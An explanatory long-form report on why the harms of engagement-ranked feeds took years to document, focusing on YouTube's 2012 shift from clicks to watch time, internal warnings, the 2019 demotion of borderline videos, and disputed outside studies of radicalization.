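# Why the harms of engagement-optimized recommender systems took years to document

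## How engagement ranking works and how the delay can be measured

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items each user of a website or app sees, usually by predicting how that user will respond to them. Examples include Facebook's News Feed, the YouTube homepage, TikTok's For You page and the film suggestions on Netflix. Most large social platforms order their feeds mainly by predicted engagement, which means recorded activity such as views, time spent, likes, comments and shares. YouTube began ranking by watch time, the minutes of video viewed, in 2012. In 2018, Facebook began using a weighted count of likes, reactions, comments and reshares that it called meaningful social interactions. Critics have since blamed such systems for spreading falsehoods, increasing political hostility, drawing viewers towards extremism and harming teenagers. The evidence took anywhere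 from months to more than a decade to appear, and researchers still dispute much of it.

### From millions of posts to one screen

The companies keep their code mostly private, but the basic design of a feed is publicly known. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) describes it using company blog posts, engineers' papers, journalism and leaked documents. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a paper on authenticity and algorithmic filtering, still relies on that description.

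Automated filters first remove items that break the platform's rules. Far too many items remain to score one by one, so a quick and fairly crude step called candidate generation cuts millions of them to about 500 that might interest the user. *Related Pins at Pinterest* (2017) describes how the image-collecting site cut billions of items to roughly 1,000. On a feed of followed accounts, the candidates are mostly posts that have appeared since the user last logged in. Elsewhere, a smaller version of the main ranking model often picks them because it needs less computing power.

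For every candidate, a machine-learning model then estimates the probability that the user will like it, comment on it, share it and so on. Engineers train the model on records of past behaviour and judge it by how accurate its predictions are. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan reduces the task to one question: how did users similar to this user engage with posts similar to this post? Users count as similar mainly because they have engaged with the same things before. The predictions are poor for any one person, and on most platforms users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them. In the aggregate, though, the predictions are good enough to identify what will become popular.

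A formula, which some companies call the value model, combines the predictions into one score. In its simplest form it is a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(share) + …

Each P is a predicted probability, and each w is a weight that sets how much that kind of response counts. In an invented example, a like counts 1 and a comment counts 10. For every 1,000 showings, the model predicts eight likes and one comment for a holiday photograph, and four likes and three comments for a post about immigration. The political post ranks first, with a score of 34 to the photograph's 18, despite having half as many predicted likes. If the weight of a comment is cut to 1, the photograph ranks first, by 9 to 7. Changing that weight reverses the ranking without any change to the prediction model or any judgment about immigration.

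For example, X (formerly Twitter) published a description with its ranking code that lists fifteen responses its model predicts, from liking and replying to blocking the author and reporting the post (X, 2026). Blocks, mutes and reports carry negative weights and push a post down. In August 2026 the company released more of the code, including parameters that weight the signals, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. It did not release the systems that predict whether a post violates its rules.

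The software sorts the candidates by score, then usually makes final adjustments so that one author or news story does not fill the screen. Companies also add terms to the formula that are unrelated to engagement, such as a penalty for probable spam or low-quality news. Thorburn and colleagues stress that no real platform ranks by engagement alone. A study that compares a live feed with an alternative therefore tests all these parts of the ranking system together.

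### The objective, and what it stands in for

A ranking objective is the quantity that engineers build the recommender to increase, such as clicks, minutes watched or comments. At Pinterest it was the likelihood that a user would save an image to a collection. People often mean different things when they argue about what a platform "maximizes". *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which came out of a workshop with staff from seven platforms, separates four meanings. The word can refer to the company's overall goals, such as daily users or revenue; its teams' goals, which managers check over six to twelve months; the measures engineers use to decide whether to launch a feature, which they typically collect for one or two weeks; or the terms in the ranking formula. An executive can therefore deny in good faith that time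 spent is the company's goal even though the formula rewards it.

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for something harder to measure. A company would like its users to be glad they came and to return for years, and perhaps would also like to benefit public life. Narayanan points out that these goals don't help software choose the next post for one person, since there is no good way to trace a single choice to its long-term result. Engagement can serve as a proxy because the platform learns immediately whether and how the user responded to each post.

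These records are useful in part because there are so many of them. Narayanan estimates that a person who watches TikTok for an hour a day generates more than half a million of them in four years. In 2016, researchers at YouTube explained that they trained their model on completed views rather than thumbs-up clicks or surveys because they had orders of magnitude more views to learn from. Survey answers may be better evidence of what viewers value, but very few viewers fill in surveys.

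Companies also have a financial incentive to optimize for engagement. Engaged users tend to come back, and they see advertisements when they do. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* notes that Facebook's parent company, Meta, has for years warned investors that a fall in engagement could significantly harm its revenue. When YouTube explained its switch to watch time, it treated longer viewing as a sign of happier viewers and also mentioned the extra revenue for its partners. Revenue is less closely tied to engagement at subscription services, which depend on renewals.

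Experiments support the commercial case for engagement ranking. Cunningham and colleagues report that Twitter users kept on a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day. When Facebook gave some users a partly chronological feed, their time on the site had fallen by 3% after ten days and was still falling when the test ended. Both experiments compared the simpler feed with the full production system, which also ranks posts by other factors, so engagement prediction may not account for the whole difference.

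This proxy is flawed because people respond to things they would rather not have seen. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content as it approaches the limit of what the rules allow, even when they say afterwards that they dislike it. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found that users did not prefer the political tweets that an engagement-based algorithm picked for them. Ranking by what users said they wanted reduced angry and hostile content, but it may also have reinforced echo chambers, so stated preference is an imperfect proxy too. Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023), at Google Research, argue more broadly that most important recommenders optimize short-sightedly for each user, which significantly reduces their long-term value.

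This explains why a company could see its ranking objective rise and learn little about whether users were better off, but it doesn't prove that users were harmed.

### Four dates and two delays

"When did they know?" is too blunt a question for these cases. Four dates make it sharper:

- the change of objective, when the company began to rank by the new quantity;
- the first internal sign of harm, meaning the earliest known record in which staff connect a harm with the ranking;
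- the first public disclosure, when people outside the company could see that evidence;
- the first outside evidence that can show cause, and not merely that a harm and a feed appeared together.

Detection delay is the time from the change of objective to the first recorded sign of harm, whether it is recorded by company staff or by outsiders such as journalists and academics. Disclosure delay is the time from the first internal sign to the date when outsiders could see the evidence. Detection takes longer when a harm builds slowly or no one measures it, while disclosure takes longer when the company keeps the evidence secret or outsiders have no legal route to the data.

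The delay can be measured from the date of an internal document to the date people outside the company received it. In a presentation dated May 6, 2018, a Facebook employee asked "Is Ranking Good?" and answered "Probably", but argued that ranked feeds, while they raised use of the site, made friendship less meaningful and let bad content spread further. Colleagues disagreed in the comments. Frances Haugen, a product manager turned whistleblower, gave this and other company documents to Congress in 2021, and the news site Gizmodo published the presentation in 2022. The delay was about three years for Congress and about four for the public.

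The example also shows how weak the first internal sign can be as evidence. A memo may show only that its writer was worried. Large companies produce many such memos, and readers who know how the story ended tend to remember the ones that proved right. The dates are also biased, because outsiders know only the documents that leaks, reporters and courts have brought out. If an older warning surfaces, the detection delay shrinks and the disclosure delay grows. Published figures are therefore more likely to overstate how long a company took to notice than how long it kept quiet.

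Most of the later evidence comes from three methods. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to one of two versions of a product and compares the results. A holdout is a group of users that the company keeps on an old version for months or years, so slow effects have time to appear. An audit is an outside study that records what a platform recommends, often using automated accounts.

Companies can run A/B tests and holdouts whenever they like, though the usual short test can miss harm that develops slowly. Outsiders can often run an audit without the company's help, using automated accounts to see what the software recommends in response to a certain pattern of clicks. Because no person is using these accounts, the audit cannot measure effects on people, such as changed opinions or lost sleep.

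### What the feeds are supposed to have done

Four alleged harms recur, and they require different kinds of evidence. Low-quality or false content is the easiest to study because raters can judge a post without knowing anything about its readers. Many of the platform staff at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe had found that posts with higher predicted engagement tended to be lower in quality, especially posts about politics and health.

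Hostility and polarization involve both the content people share and how they feel, and researchers have to measure these separately. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden found that people on Facebook and Twitter shared posts about the opposing political side about twice as often as posts about their own. Sharing rates don't measure affective polarization, which is the gap between a person's feelings towards their own party and towards the other one.

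Radicalization, the adoption of extremist beliefs, is rarer, and an average over millions of users can easily hide it. Damage to young users' mental health can be hidden in the same way, since a run of dieting videos may seriously harm someone with an eating disorder without affecting most viewers. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes the evidence on adolescent well-being as mixed, with signs of benefit as well as harm.

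Claims about each of these harms vary widely in strength. For a video that praises extreme dieting, the weakest claim is that the platform carries it, which anyone can prove by finding it there. A stronger claim is that the ranking shows it to more people, or to the same people more often, than some other ranking would. The strongest is that seeing it makes some viewers ill who would otherwise have stayed well.

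The exposure claim needs a comparison, and the result can depend on which one is used. Among the Twitter users, the share of posts seen that the company's measure classed as marginally abusive was about 8% higher on the chronological feed than on the ranked feed, probably because Twitter's ranking included quality terms as well as engagement. It is also hard to separate a recommender's effects from those of what people create, seek out and share across several platforms, as Stray and colleagues warn. Narayanan thinks it a mistake to blame either the algorithm or human nature, because each affects the other.

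In public debate, people easily mistake evidence that users were exposed to content for evidence that it changed them. Brookings' *How do recommender systems work on digital platforms*, for example, cites research that recommenders "clearly exposed users to far-right extremist movements". Even if that is right, it doesn't show how many of those users adopted new beliefs.

Experiments also show the gap between the two claims. Cunningham and colleagues found that changes to ranking often shift what users report seeing, but typically move broad measures such as well-being and polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months, a twentieth of the ordinary spread between people. They caution that this does not prove platforms have no such effects. A small average can hide a large effect on a few users, and a change in public debate also reaches the comparison group.

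The four dates can therefore differ between claims, even claims about the same harm at the same company. Staff may record an increase in exposure within months of the company adopting a new objective, while evidence that the exposure changed anyone may come years later or not at all.

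## 2012 to 2019: YouTube ranks by watch time, and staff warn of the results

When Cristos Goodrow took charge of YouTube's search and recommendation software in early 2011, his engineers were training it to produce as many clicks as possible, and views rose sharply. In Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015), he said they studied how people were using the site and found that someone who wanted to see a recent fight would click on a picture of a punch landing and get a man in his living room talking about the punch. The viewer would try one video after another, and the software counted each of these failures as a success.

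Ranking by clicks also rewarded the people who made such videos, because views earned them advertising revenue. YouTube acknowledged the problem in 2012 with a joke about cleavage in thumbnails.

### From clicks to minutes

On March 12, 2012, YouTube told video makers in *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* that from the following week it would choose its suggestions mainly by time watched, though it would still take clicks into account. It compared ranking by clicks to recommending a television show because many people had flipped to it while changing channels.

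Engineers made the switch on March 15. Daily views immediately fell by about 20%. Goodrow alternated between pride and panic until he saw from the data that as many people were visiting as before and were watching for longer. Some video makers phoned because they thought the site was broken. One told him that he had quit his job to make these videos and could no longer pay his mortgage.

YouTube explained its reasoning in a post, which Adweek's *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views With Updated Search* dates to August 2012 and YouTube's British blog carried on September 6. People were watching four billion hours of video a month, but the average household spent several hours a day on television, and the company wanted to grow. Its software would now favour videos that led to longer sessions on the site, counting both the suggested video and whatever the viewer watched next.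 If people watched more, the company wrote, "it signals to us that they're happier with the content they've found".

Watch time was a reasonable measure for fixing the problem of misleading thumbnails, since someone who watches a video for ten minutes is more likely to have got what the thumbnail promised than someone who leaves after ten seconds. It is a much weaker measure of a video's quality in general. Once the misleading thumbnails are gone, extra minutes may come from better videos, but they may also come from habit or from a viewer who is too tired to stop. Goodrow himself later made this point on YouTube's blog, where he admitted to staying up late watching random videos and wrote that "not all watchtime is equal".

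On October 12, 2012, YouTube extended the change to search. It announced that its experiments had been positive, resulting in "less clicking, more watching". The experiments had confirmed that ranking by watch time increased watch time, but they were evidence that viewers were better off only on the assumption that more viewing meant happier viewers.

### A billion hours a day

The company also set a target of one billion hours of viewing a day. Bloomberg's *YouTube executives ignored warnings, letting toxic videos run rampant* (2019) traces the target to Salar Kamangar, who ran YouTube in 2012, and to the company's conclusion that it could show people more advertisements if they watched more. YouTube was a third of the way there when Susan Wojcicki became chief executive in 2014, and it reached the target in October 2016.

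Wojcicki said that the billion-hour goal gave her technical staff a "North Star". Bergen and Shaw (2019) report in *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* that YouTube uses its company metrics as targets for most decisions, including how it pays staff and builds its recommender.

YouTube used watch time both to rank videos and to judge its teams. A video that held people's attention by frightening them with a falsehood therefore ranked well and also moved the company closer to its target. If the company had used a different measure for each purpose, a gap between the two might have warned managers that something was wrong. A former senior manager told Bloomberg that staff had been "so in the weeds trying to hit our goals" that they may never have looked up.

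### How the model converts minutes into a ranking

In 2015 YouTube began using a neural network to make its recommendations. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, by three Google engineers (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016), describes the system's two steps, which are common to most feeds. One model cuts millions of videos to a few hundred, and another scores those that remain.

The scoring model learns from impressions. An impression is one instance of the site suggesting a particular video to a particular user. For each impression, the training data records whether the user clicked and, if so, how long they watched.

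The engineers used logistic regression, a statistical method that normally estimates the probability of a yes-or-no event such as a click. It works with the odds, which are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If YouTube shows a video 1,000 times and gets 40 clicks, the odds of a click are 40 to 960, or about 0.04.

Covington and colleagues changed the way the method counts. In The Morning Paper's *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), a summary that quotes the key passages, the technique appears as "weighted logistic regression". Each click counts as many times as the number of minutes watched, while each impression without a click counts once. If the 40 people who clicked watched for eight minutes each, the 40 becomes 320, and the odds become 320 to 960, or about 0.33. In general:

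odds = total minutes watched ÷ impressions without a click = E(T) ÷ (1 − p)

Here E(T) is the expected watch time per impression, counting impressions without a click as zero minutes, and p is the share of impressions that led to a click. *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (2022) puts p at around 0.01 on YouTube. Dividing E(T) by 1 − p, or about 0.99, barely changes it, so the odds nearly equal the expected watch time and YouTube can rank videos by the odds alone.

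The approximation holds only while clicks are rare. In *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression*, srome tested it on simulated data in which half of all impressions led to a click. The model estimated 12.6, twice the average watch time of 6.3 in the data.

The table gives an invented example, in which the site shows each of three videos 1,000 times.

| Video | Clicks | Minutes per click | Minutes per impression | Odds the model learns |
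|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading thumbnail | 100 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Cooking lesson | 40 | 8 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| False cancer cure | 40 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

Ranking by clicks would put the video with the misleading thumbnail first, because 10% of people click on it and only 4% click on each of the others. It comes last when the videos are ranked by expected watch time. The cooking lesson yields more than six times as many minutes from the same number of showings, so the new score does stop the misleading thumbnail from winning.

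Ranking by watch time also puts the false cancer cure above the cooking lesson. The score depends only on how many people click and how long they stay, so it would be the same if the cure worked, or if half the viewers later regretted watching. Bloomberg found a real seven-minute video on YouTube called "Every cancer can be cured in weeks", which had more than seven million views.

The engineers knew that watch time was an imperfect measure. They wrote that they "rarely observe the ground truth of user satisfaction", and they preferred watch time to clicks because it penalized deceptive videos that people abandoned. Bloomberg pointed out that they didn't discuss misinformation or political extremism.

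Their model also had a narrower goal than the one YouTube had announced in 2012. The company had told video makers that it wanted longer sessions, but the training records covered only the minutes users spent on the video they clicked. A video can do well by that measure and still lead people to leave the site. According to Goodrow, staff noticed sensational tabloid videos on people's homepages in 2015 and took steps to demote them. He also reported that when YouTube demoted such videos, total watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with leaving them alone. A recommender built to increase watch time had therefore been choosing some videos that reduced it. Conspiracy videos may have had a different effect, and Goodrow gave no comparable figure for them.

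### What staff told the company

Most of what the public knows about warnings inside YouTube in these years comes from Bloomberg's investigation. Bloomberg spoke to more than twenty current and recent employees, most of whom asked not to be named, and quoted no internal documents. Its sources were also looking back after several years of bad press, which could have made them remember being more worried than they were.

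Yonatan Zunger, a privacy engineer at Google, spoke on the record. Before he left the company in 2016, he proposed a category between the videos that YouTube removed and those it recommended freely. YouTube would keep videos that came close to breaking its rules but stop recommending them. He argued that people acting in bad faith quickly learn where the limits are and get as close to them as they can. The proposal went to YouTube's head of policy, and the company rejected it.

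By Goodrow's account, YouTube had already stopped recommending racy and violent videos in 2011, a year before the switch to watch time, and had demoted tabloid material in 2015. Zunger was asking YouTube to treat another kind of video the same way, although software would have had more trouble recognizing that kind. Reza Zadeh, whose company sells video-analysis software, told Bergen and Shaw that such software could find every video about the moon landing but struggled to tell which ones denied that it happened.

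After YouTube switched to ranking by watch time in 2012, the earliest sign of trouble it has described is the tabloid videos of 2015, which would make the detection delay about three years. The disclosure delay for Zunger's proposal was about another three years, ending when Bloomberg published its investigation in April 2019.

Staff raised the subject again three days after Donald Trump's election in November 2016, when an employee complained at Wojcicki's weekly staff meeting that publishers such as Breitbart News and Infowars dominated the most-watched election videos. The complaint started a wide discussion, according to someone who was there, but did not immediately change policy.

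Around early 2018, another employee tried to measure the problem. YouTube groups its videos into categories, and this employee collected videos from the "alt-right", a far-right movement loosely tied to Trump, into a separate one. By engagement, it ranked with music, sports and gaming among the most popular categories on the site. A person familiar with the executive team told Bloomberg that they did not recall seeing the experiment.

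The employee's ranking can't show that the recommender made these videos popular, since viewers may have found them through searches, subscriptions or links on other sites. The ranking also seems inconsistent with YouTube's later statement that borderline content, its name for videos that come close to breaking its rules, made up a fraction of 1% of US viewing. They could both be right, since much alt-right commentary may have stayed well within the rules. Bloomberg also did not report which videos the employee included or how they calculated engagement.

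According to a former executive, YouTube's lawyers advised employees outside moderation not to search for questionable videos, such as viral lies about the Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg. The lawyers gave this advice only verbally. The executive understood them to mean that knowing about the videos would weaken YouTube's legal position.

Bloomberg linked the advice to the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, and suggested that a company could lose this protection by behaving too much like an editor. That is a doubtful reading, since Congress wrote the law partly so that websites could moderate without becoming liable for everything they missed. (The law did not save YouTube from a verdict against it in 2026, in litigation over teenagers' mental health.)

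The story comes from one anonymous source, and nobody wrote the advice down, so outsiders can't check it. If the story is true, the advice would have lengthened both delays, because fewer employees would have looked for harm, and those who followed the advice would have left fewer documents for a reporter or a court to find.

The engineers did not see choosing the objective as their job. When Paul Covington presented the 2016 paper at a conference the following March, someone asked him how engineers decided what their algorithms should aim for. He called it "kind of a product decision" and explained that the product division named a metric to increase and the engineers increased it. The metric was therefore chosen by people who understood less well than the engineers what the model rewarded.

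In 2017, YouTube's management was planning to make engagement matter even more through Project Bean, which would have paid video makers according to how many people watched and for how long, even when a video carried no advertisements. One person involved thought that Alex Jones, the conspiracy theorist behind Infowars, would probably have become one of the site's best-paid stars. Wojcicki presented the plan that October to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, who rejected it. Two of Bloomberg's sources said he was partly worried about feeding people more of what they already believed. A third said the plan would have made payments too complicated.

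In February 2018, a video accusing survivors of the Parkland school shooting of being actors spread through YouTube's trending page. Policy staff suggested limiting the page to vetted news sources, and management refused, according to a person who knew of the decision but not the reason for it. That July, YouTube announced that it would feature established news outlets in its news sections.

### What YouTube said in reply

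A YouTube spokeswoman denied that the company put engagement above everything else and said it had spent the previous two years working on its content problems. She said it had increased the number of people dealing with content across Google to 10,000 and had updated its policies more than 30 times in 2018. On the election videos, the company said that extreme content generally "does not perform well on the platform".

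Goodrow later expanded on this argument. He wrote that YouTube had no evidence that borderline content was more engaging on average than other content, and that flat-earth videos got far fewer views on average than videos saying the earth is round. He added that many advertisers refuse to appear beside borderline videos, so YouTube misses a chance to make money each time someone watches one.

The averages are evidence against the idea that extreme videos appeal to everyone, but a personalized recommender ranks videos by how long it estimates a particular user will watch, not by their average appeal. A video that bores 99 people in 100 can still have the highest expected watch time for the hundredth, and the software can use that person's viewing history to estimate it. Goodrow himself wrote that borderline content satisfies "only a very small portion of viewers", who are the people a critic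 would worry about.

YouTube also said that it had stopped relying on watch time alone, but it gave several dates for the change. In one statement to Bloomberg, it said the change came in late 2016, when it added a measure of "social responsibility" that drew on shares, likes and dislikes. In another statement, it said that since 2017 it had recommended videos using a metric called "responsibility", which included viewer surveys. About nine days after the investigation appeared, Bergen and Shaw reported a third version, in which YouTube changed the algorithm in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction". In January 2019, YouTube had said only that it began using satisfaction signals "a few years ago".

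The company may have added these signals in stages, in which case all the statements could be accurate. By any of the dates given to Bloomberg, the correction came more than four years after the switch to watch time, either around when YouTube reached its billion hours or later. YouTube wouldn't describe the metrics in detail, so outsiders couldn't tell how much weight it gave them.

In the post, Goodrow explains that YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counts the time they spent on it as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. Because most people never fill in a survey, the company trains a model to predict their answers and tests it on real answers kept out of the training data.

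Surveys of this kind help with videos that viewers regret watching, but much less with false ones, because people who believe a false video may be delighted with it. Becca Lewis, a researcher at Stanford University, made this objection to Bergen and Shaw in 2019. She found that likes outnumbered dislikes by more than 30 to one on the five most recent videos from Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accuse of promoting white supremacy. Goodrow later conceded the point, writing that someone may report being "very satisfied" by a flat-earth video that YouTube still would not want to recommend.

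YouTube was also developing a measure called "quality watch time", meant to identify videos that did something more constructive than keep people looking at their phones. According to Bergen and Shaw, YouTube had not decided how the measure would work as of April 2019. PPC Land reports that a YouTube director named Beaupré described the aim as long-term value to the user and said that no single metric indicated value well.

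### Warnings in public

Guillaume Chaslot, who had worked on YouTube's recommender, says he saw the problem very early. Google fired him in 2013, citing his job performance. Chaslot says the real reason was that he pushed too hard for changes after becoming alarmed at the methods the company used to keep people on the site. If his account is right, someone inside YouTube was objecting within two years of the switch to watch time. No public document supports either version.

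Before the 2016 election, he wrote a program that recorded which videos YouTube recommended most often. Responsible Intelligent Systems (2017), a project at Utrecht University, described some of his results in April 2017. After a video about climate change, 70% of the recommended videos called climate change a hoax. After a search on whether the earth was flat or round, 90% of the recommendations promoted a flat earth. The project said this happened because the software aimed to increase watch time and conspiracy videos were good at doing that.

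The numbers don't show that watch time was to blame. Goodrow says that people have uploaded far more videos claiming the earth is flat than claiming it is round, presumably because few people see any need to argue for a round earth. If he is right, a recommender that picked videos on the subject at random would also have recommended mostly flat-earth ones. To show that watch time was the cause, Chaslot would have needed to compare YouTube's choices with those of a different ranking of the same videos, which only the company could easily run.

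His warnings reached a much larger audience in February 2018, when the Guardian reported his findings and the Wall Street Journal published an investigation he had helped with. The Journal found that YouTube often recommended far-right or far-left videos to people who had been watching fairly mainstream news. A search for information about the flu vaccine led to anti-vaccination conspiracy theories.

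*YouTube, the Great Radicalizer* (Tufekci, 2018), a New York Times essay by the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, turned these findings into a general charge against the company. Tufekci recalled that after she watched Trump rallies for an article, YouTube offered her white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial. When she watched Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders on a new account, it soon recommended left-wing conspiracy theories about the September 11 attacks. Videos about vegetarianism led to videos about veganism, and videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons. She blamed Google's business model and suggested that the algorithm had learned that people are drawn to more extreme versions of what they started with.

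Morris (2018), in *How YouTube Pushes Viewers Towards Extremism*, called her exercise "unscientific" but added that the Wall Street Journal had come to similar conclusions. Tufekci did no systematic count, and she cited Chaslot's findings and the Journal's in support of her own. Chaslot had also worked with the Journal, so these three results were not independent. None of them could show how the recommendations affected the people who received them. Tufekci wrote that good data were hard to get because Google was reluctant to share them.

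YouTube officials responded that, in internal tests, people who watched one extreme video were on average recommended more moderate ones, according to a New York Times report quoted by Hmm Daily (2019). They declined to share the data or give any examples. Outside researchers had to work without that data for the next eight years, and their studies disagree about whether YouTube radicalizes people.

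### The correction of 2019

In January 2019, about three years after Zunger made his proposal, YouTube adopted something very close to it. The company said it would begin to reduce recommendations of borderline content and of videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were phony miracle cures for serious illnesses, claims that the earth is flat and blatant falsehoods about events such as the September 11 attacks. People could still find the videos by searching the site, and a channel's subscribers might still see them recommended. The change would affect less than 1% of the videos on YouTube and start with a very small set in the United States.

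Chaslot called the decision "a historic victory", according to Tubefilter's *Former Algorithm Engineer Guillaume Chaslot Calls YouTube's Decision To Stop Recommending Conspiracy* (2019).

To find the videos, YouTube pays people outside the company to judge samples by published guidelines. Each video gets up to nine opinions, and doctors advise on medical claims. Engineers then train software to imitate these judgments and apply it to hundreds of thousands of hours of video a day. For the first time, the ranking included an estimate of whether a video was misleading or harmful, which watch time and survey answers could not provide.

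In December, YouTube reported in *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* that, after more than 30 changes, US watch time of borderline content and harmful misinformation from recommendations for channels the user didn't subscribe to had fallen by 70% on average. YouTube compared the period from September 17 to October 14, 2019, with the level in January, when the changes began.

If the figure is accurate, YouTube cut this kind of viewing by more than two-thirds within nine months. That makes it hard to argue that the company could only reflect what its viewers wanted. It also means that much of this viewing had come from recommendations until then, whether or not ranking by watch time was the reason.

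But the figure leaves out views that came by other routes, such as searches, subscriptions and links from other sites. Suppose recommendations to non-subscribers accounted for half of all borderline viewing in January. A 70% fall in that half would reduce the total by only 35%, and by less if some viewers went looking for the videos themselves. YouTube didn't publish the total or the number of hours behind the percentage. Goodrow later wrote that borderline content gets most of its views from other sources.

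YouTube also used its own software to identify which videos counted, so the result would omit any the software missed. Comparing January with autumn is weaker evidence than an A/B test, because changes in the news or in what people uploaded may have caused some of the decline.

YouTube also stressed that borderline content, which came close to breaking its rules, made up a fraction of 1% of what Americans watched, and that meditation videos had more daily watch time than borderline content and harmful misinformation combined. A small share of YouTube's viewing can still be a lot of video, since half of 1% of a billion hours a day would be five million hours.

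Thompson (2020), in *YouTube's Plot to Silence Conspiracy Theories*, pointed out that nobody outside YouTube could confirm the 70% figure because the company wouldn't release its data. The best outside check, described in the same WIRED article, came from Berkeley professor Hany Farid. His team tracked how often YouTube recommended conspiracy videos and found that the rate began to fall significantly in early 2019, just as the company started making its changes. By early 2020 it was 40% below its 2018 peak.

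His 40% and YouTube's 70% can both be right, since he counted recommendations, using his own definition of a conspiracy video, while the company counted minutes watched. Before the change, ten channels had accounted for 20% of the conspiracy recommendations he recorded, and afterwards their share "basically went to zero". Their decline could account for about half of the fall. Nicas (2020), in *Can YouTube Quiet Its Conspiracy Theorists?*, also found that YouTube was recommending conspiracy theories far less than a year earlier, but that its progress was uneven and it was still promoting certain types.

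## 2013 to 2026: outside studies disagree about YouTube and radicalization

Farid's count showed that YouTube recommended fewer conspiracy videos after 2019, but it didn't measure whether the earlier recommendations had drawn anyone into extremism. Academics have published studies related to that question since 2013. Some studies found that YouTube's software leads people towards extreme videos, and others found that it leads them away. The findings differ partly because the studies measured different things and because YouTube changed the system before most of the studies began.

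### What YouTube suggested beside far-right videos

The earliest of these studies, *The Extreme Right Filter Bubble* (O'Callaghan, Greene and colleagues, 2013), used data from just after the switch to watch time. The researchers collected the YouTube links that far-right accounts posted on Twitter between June 2012 and May 2013. They took up to 50 videos from each linked channel and used YouTube's public data service to find the ten videos most closely related to each video. They then grouped the channels by the words in their videos' titles, descriptions and keywords, and labelled the groups by hand, with labels such as neo-Nazi, anti-Islam, sport and gaming.

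This gave them 6,573 far-right channels in English and 1,123 in German. In both languages, the channels YouTube ranked as most closely related to a far-right channel were mostly far-right too. Other kinds of channel became more common further down the list but never outnumbered the far-right ones. About 94% of the far-right channels were also among the top ten related channels for another far-right channel, so a viewer who kept clicking could easily have kept returning to the same ones.

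The researchers acknowledged that the related-video feature may simply have been working as intended. Someone listening to a neo-Nazi band may well want to hear another one. They also started from far-right channels, so their results don't show how viewers reached their first far-right video. They had no data from before March 2012, when YouTube still ranked mainly by clicks, so they couldn't tell whether ranking by watch time had made the suggestions more one-sided.

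### Comments, and accounts with no history

Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, looked for people who had moved from milder channels to extreme ones. They sorted 281 channels into three groups. The "Intellectual Dark Web" consisted of academics and podcasters, such as Jordan Peterson and Joe Rogan, who discuss controversial subjects. The "alt-lite" rejected white supremacy but often flirted with its ideas. The "alt-right" group contained the most extreme channels. The researchers also included 68 media channels for comparison.

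The researchers had no records of what people watched, so they used 72 million comments instead. In 2017, about 1.25 million people commented on videos from the two milder groups and on nothing else in the sample. Of those the researchers could still follow in 2018, about 12% had commented on an alt-right video, compared with roughly 5% of people who had started with the media channels. About 40% of the people commenting on alt-right videos in 2018 had once commented only on videos from the milder groups.

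Comments are an imperfect substitute for views, because few viewers write them and some who do are there to argue. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues read 900 random comments and found only five that criticized the video, which mostly resolves the concern about arguing. The small share of viewers who comment is harder to dismiss as a problem, although alt-right videos had nearly one comment for every five views by 2018, a far higher rate than the media channels had. The comments are fairly good evidence that some people moved towards the alt-right, but not of what caused the move.

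To study the software itself, the team recorded more than two million video recommendations and about 14,000 channel recommendations between May and July 2019, without logging in. They then simulated a person who starts on one channel and follows five random recommendations. Starting from an alt-lite channel, this person came across an alt-right channel about one time in 25 by following recommended channels, but only about one time in 2,000 by following recommended videos. Even the second figure is probably too high, because the video simulation left out the many recommendations that led to channels outside the sample.

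By then YouTube had been demoting borderline videos for several months. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues noted that the site might have promoted alt-right videos more widely in the past.

That December, Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019) followed with a rebuttal, *Algorithmic Extremism*. They sorted 816 political channels into 18 overlapping types, from late-night talk shows to white identitarians, and recorded which channels YouTube recommended beside each type's videos. They found the recommendations favoured mainstream media and cable news over independent channels, and concluded that the algorithm "actively discourages" viewers from visiting extremist content.

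Ledwich and Zaitsev had collected these recommendations with an anonymous account that had never watched a video. They conceded that a logged-in user might get a different list, but thought it would be strange for YouTube to apply vastly different criteria to logged-in and anonymous users. In *A critique of "Algorithmic Extremism"*, McCann rewrote the paper's abstract to claim only what he thought the data supported, a result about new YouTube users with no viewing history. According to Quartz's *It's hard to know if YouTube's algorithm promotes radicalization*, Ledwich and Zaitsev replied that they had real-world confirmation, and pointed to conspiracy theorists' complaints about the algorithm.

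Tubefilter went further than McCann and overstated the case, writing that the algorithm was "literally incapable" of leading an anonymous user to increasingly radical videos. YouTube's suggestions also depend on the video that is playing, so a chain of them can lead to extreme videos even if YouTube has no data about the viewer. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had found such chains, although they were rare.

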